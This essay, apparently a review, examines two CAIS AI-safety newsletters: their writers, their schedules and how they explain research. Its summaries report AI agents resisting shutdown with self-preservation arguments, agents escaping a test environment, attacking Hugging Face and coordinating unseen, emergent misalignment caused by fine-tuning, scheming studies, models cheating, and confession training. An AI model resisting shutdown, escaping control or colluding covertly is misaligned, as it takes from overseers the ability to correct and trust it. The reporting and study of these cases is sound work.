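In 2021, Hendrycks covered fifteen papers in the first issue, most of them in a line each. Since issue 16, each item has opened with a summary labeled "TLDR", usually one sentence long. Several paragraphs about the research follow, and then a section headed "Why This Matters".

Issue 18 of the ML Safety Newsletter, *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, includes an item on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Researchers at Truthful AI, a safety research group, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to call American birds by their standard 1838 names. The model then answered in the dialect and with the opinions and general knowledge of the period, even when the question had nothing to do with birds. It described the electric telegraph as a recent invention, and its answers reflected 19th-century gender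 roles.

The researchers' explanation is that the bird names fit more than one rule. The model could have learned "I live in the modern day but give archaic bird names when asked". Instead it seems to have learned "I live in 1838", which is simpler and affects its answers on every subject. The same idea might explain the group's earlier finding that models trained to write unsafe code behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to software. Being unsafe in general may be simpler for a model to learn than being safe except when writing code. This remains a hypothesis, and it would be more convincing if researchers could measure which rule is simpler before running the experiment.

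Under "Why This Matters", Blair pointed out that a developer who screens fine-tuning data for harmful content can miss harmless-looking examples that still change how the model behaves. It was unclear how often ordinary training data had such effects.

The bird item requires much less background than the TruthfulQA item of 2021, which gave a result but no sample question. The telegraph example alone conveys most of the finding. But the bird item gives no figures, so the reader can't tell whether the model answered as if it were 1838 nearly always or only occasionally. Blair also assumed that readers knew what fine-tuning was. In issue 16, the writers explained prediction markets in a parenthesis but named four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, without explaining what they test. The format suits people who follow AI closely but don't read papers. That is a wider audience than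 the one Hendrycks started with, though still narrower than the general public.

Issue 16 of the ML Safety Newsletter, *Prophet Arena*, returned to two subjects from earlier years. The first was forecasting, where models had been far behind human experts in 2022. Prophet Arena is a benchmark that tests how well models predict events that people are betting on at Kalshi, a prediction market. The events haven't happened yet, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The benchmark scores models partly on calibration, which means that events they rate as 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. Most models were better calibrated and made more profit than the average human forecaster on Kalshi, but the best humans still beat all of them.

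The second subject was dangerous knowledge. CAIS's 2024 method worked on finished models, but issue 16 covered two groups of researchers who filtered harmful material out of the data before training. In one group's models, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters, filtering did not reduce performance on ordinary benchmarks and made retraining for harmful purposes much harder. The writers noted that filtering doesn't help if an attacker gives the model the missing information while it is in use.

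The ML Safety Newsletter's writers still criticised research, as Hendrycks had done in the early issues. Issue 15 covered the UK AI Security Institute's objections to studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. The institute said that some of these studies rely on anecdotes from unrealistic settings, lack control conditions and describe models in language borrowed from human psychology. The writers thought some of the objections were unfair, but warned that the research could look alarmist if researchers ignored them.

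An item in the same issue on Palisade Research's shutdown experiments shows how hard the advice is to follow. Most of the agents tested tried to cancel a shutdown in a "non-negligible" number of trials, and some justified this with arguments for self-preservation. The writers gave no rates and described the agents as resisting, the kind of wording the institute had warned about.

### Who writes the two newsletters

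Blair's LessWrong profile includes the line "I write the ML Safety Newsletter". Reletter lists Hendrycks as an author too, and his name is on every issue of the general newsletter from 75 to 86. As director, he may approve both newsletters without writing much of either, so his byline doesn't show how much he wrote.

The AI Safety Newsletter had several lead writers within a year. Its podcast feed lists Nick Stockton first on issues 66 to 68, from December 2025 to early February 2026. CAIS advertised for an editor in issue 68. Blair's LessWrong posts include issues 69, 70 and 71, from 13 March to 10 April. By issue 74, on 3 June, Laura Hiscott was writing the newsletter. Blair was probably filling in between two lead writers, although Blair's posts also include issue 65, from October 2025.

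Hiscott is listed first on all twelve issues of the AI Safety Newsletter from 75 to 86, and Blair is also listed on two of them. One of the two, *AISN #79*, followed up on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers had since revealed at a security conference that the agents had been communicating and working together unnoticed. The subject suited the writer of the technical newsletter, but CAIS doesn't seem to have had a rule of involving Blair in such issues, since issue 80 covered two technical reports on the same incident and doesn't list Blair.

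### The general newsletter's schedule and subjects

The general newsletter came out about every 16 days between December 2024 and October 2025, faster than in 2024. It then slowed to an average of 34 days between issues for issues 65 to 69, with a 47-day gap before issue 68. Between 29 October 2025 and 13 March 2026, CAIS published five issues of the general newsletter and three of the technical one, the closest the two had come to an equal pace since the general newsletter began. The shortage of writers is a likely cause of the slowdown, given the job advertisement.

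The AI Safety Newsletter's pace recovered in the spring. According to its archive, every issue from 78 (4 August) to 86 (24 November) came out 14 days after the one before.

| Newsletter | Issues | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Newsletter | 14 to 19 | Mid-2025 to March 2026 | About 54 days |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 45 to 65 | December 2024 to October 2025 | 15.7 days |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 65 to 69 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 33.8 days |
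| AI Safety Newsletter | 69 to 77 | March to July 2026 | 16.3 days |
| AI Safety Newsletter | 77 to 86 | July to November 2026 | 14 days |

Most of these issues led with politics or company news. Issue 82 covered the start of a US-China dialogue on AI, and issue 83 covered an accord that six AI companies signed with the White House. Issue 85 reported that the US midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed regulation. Issue 86 was about accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as it became a public company.

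Research had become less prominent in the AI Safety Newsletter by 2026. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists eighteen issues, from 68 to 85, and only two of their titles refer to research, one on AI wellbeing and one on AI betrayal. In 2024, five or six of eighteen titles did. Titles are a crude measure, since issue 82 also had an item on a benchmark of how readily models cheat. The change is consistent with both the return of the technical newsletter, which gave CAIS another place to put research, and an increase in political news about AI in 2026.

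When Hiscott did explain research, she avoided jargon. Issue 74 covered an OpenAI model's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The same issue summarised CAIS's paper on betrayal, in which AI systems turn against the people who use them. This can happen because an adversary has covertly changed their loyalties, an adversary has openly taken them over, or their developers accidentally gave them the wrong goals. CAIS argued that the first two dangers could do some good, because governments that can't be sure of their AI systems may hesitate to use them in weapons, and companies may hesitate to let theirs build their successors.

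Each paragraph of that item opens with a bold sentence that gives its main point, so a reader can skim it much as a subscriber to the technical newsletter can read only the TLDR lines. The item includes no objections to CAIS's argument, though an obvious one is that fear of betrayal would have to outweigh the competitive pressure Hendrycks described in his 2023 paper on natural selection. A government that expects its rivals to take the risk may well take it too.

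### Two issues a day apart

On 12 March 2026, Blair posted issue 19 of the technical newsletter on LessWrong, and issue 69 of the general newsletter followed on 13 March. Their estimated reading times on LessWrong are five and four minutes respectively, so the two issues are similar in length.

Issue 69, "Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security", covered the relationship between the US military and Anthropic, a leading AI company. April's issue 71 included a segment on the lawsuit between the two, according to the podcast directory Play Podcasts (2026).

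Issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, covered four papers and no political news. In the first, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 to report its breaches of the company's safety policy. In a quarter of the training exercises, the model did a task and then stated whether it had complied, and a second model judged whether the statement was accurate. The researchers rewarded accuracy even when the model admitted to a breach. If they had punished confessed breaches, the model could have avoided punishment by keeping quiet instead of behaving well.

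In tests that tempted the model to cheat or make things up, it confessed much more often than the ordinary version. Blair wrote that in every observed case where it failed to confess, it was confused rather than hiding something. That is a strong claim about a model's motives, and Blair doesn't explain in the item how the researchers distinguished confusion from concealment.

The second paper compared AI agents with ten professionals at finding weaknesses in a large university's computer network. The best agent, which used models available in August 2025 and cost $59 an hour, outscored nine of the professionals. Blair argued that cheap attacks could be especially dangerous for critical infrastructure, which often runs on outdated software. The experiment tested only one university's network, so Blair was extrapolating, though reasonably. In September, the general newsletter led with a report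 that AI was assisting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

In the third paper, researchers from CAIS and two universities concluded that stealing a model from a secure data centre was easier than earlier analyses had assumed. The fourth looked at conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of disempowerment, such as users letting the assistant make personal decisions for them or coming away with a distorted picture of reality.

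Blair's TLDR for the fourth paper began, "An increasing number of Claude users are becoming disempowered", which is a firmer and more worrying claim than the study supports. In the text below it, Blair wrote more cautiously that signs of disempowerment had become more common in conversations on which users had sent feedback, and that chat records alone are a poor measure of how many people actually lose control of anything. People who send feedback may also differ from other users.

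Security was the only concern the two issues shared. Issue 69 covered a current conflict over who controls AI, while issue 19 covered what researchers had recently measured. Those measurements would have been nearly as useful to readers a month later, so a two-month gap between issues is tolerable for the technical newsletter, though it would hardly have worked for the general one's coverage of an election.

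### Three publications

CAIS now presents the newsletters as two of its three publications. The third, AI Frontiers, publishes commentary and debate by specialists on subjects such as the economy and national security. CAIS mentions research in its descriptions of all three, so the publications differ more in how they treat a subject than in which subjects they cover. For example, the AI Safety Newsletter might report a new paper as news, the ML Safety Newsletter might summarize it, and AI Frontiers might publish an argument about it.

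CAIS sends readers from the general newsletter to the technical one more than the other way round. The AI Safety Newsletter's home page recommends the ML Safety Newsletter, along with AI Frontiers, and the notes to its podcast episodes direct listeners to the ML Safety Newsletter "for technical safety research". *MLSN #9* referred readers to the general newsletter, but issues 15, 16, 18 and 19 don't, although their closing notes list AI Frontiers and CAIS's website, textbook and paper on superintelligence. This omission is strange now that the technical newsletter is easier to read and more likely to attract people who would also want the general one.

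CAIS's publications page has no subscriber numbers, and the December 2024 figure for the general newsletter is still the latest available. The copies on LessWrong attract little notice. Issue 17 of the technical newsletter received 5 points from users, and the four general issues from 2025 and 2026 on Blair's list received between 5 and 10 each. The day after issue 17, a post that Blair wrote independently about Google's Gemini 3 received 178 points.
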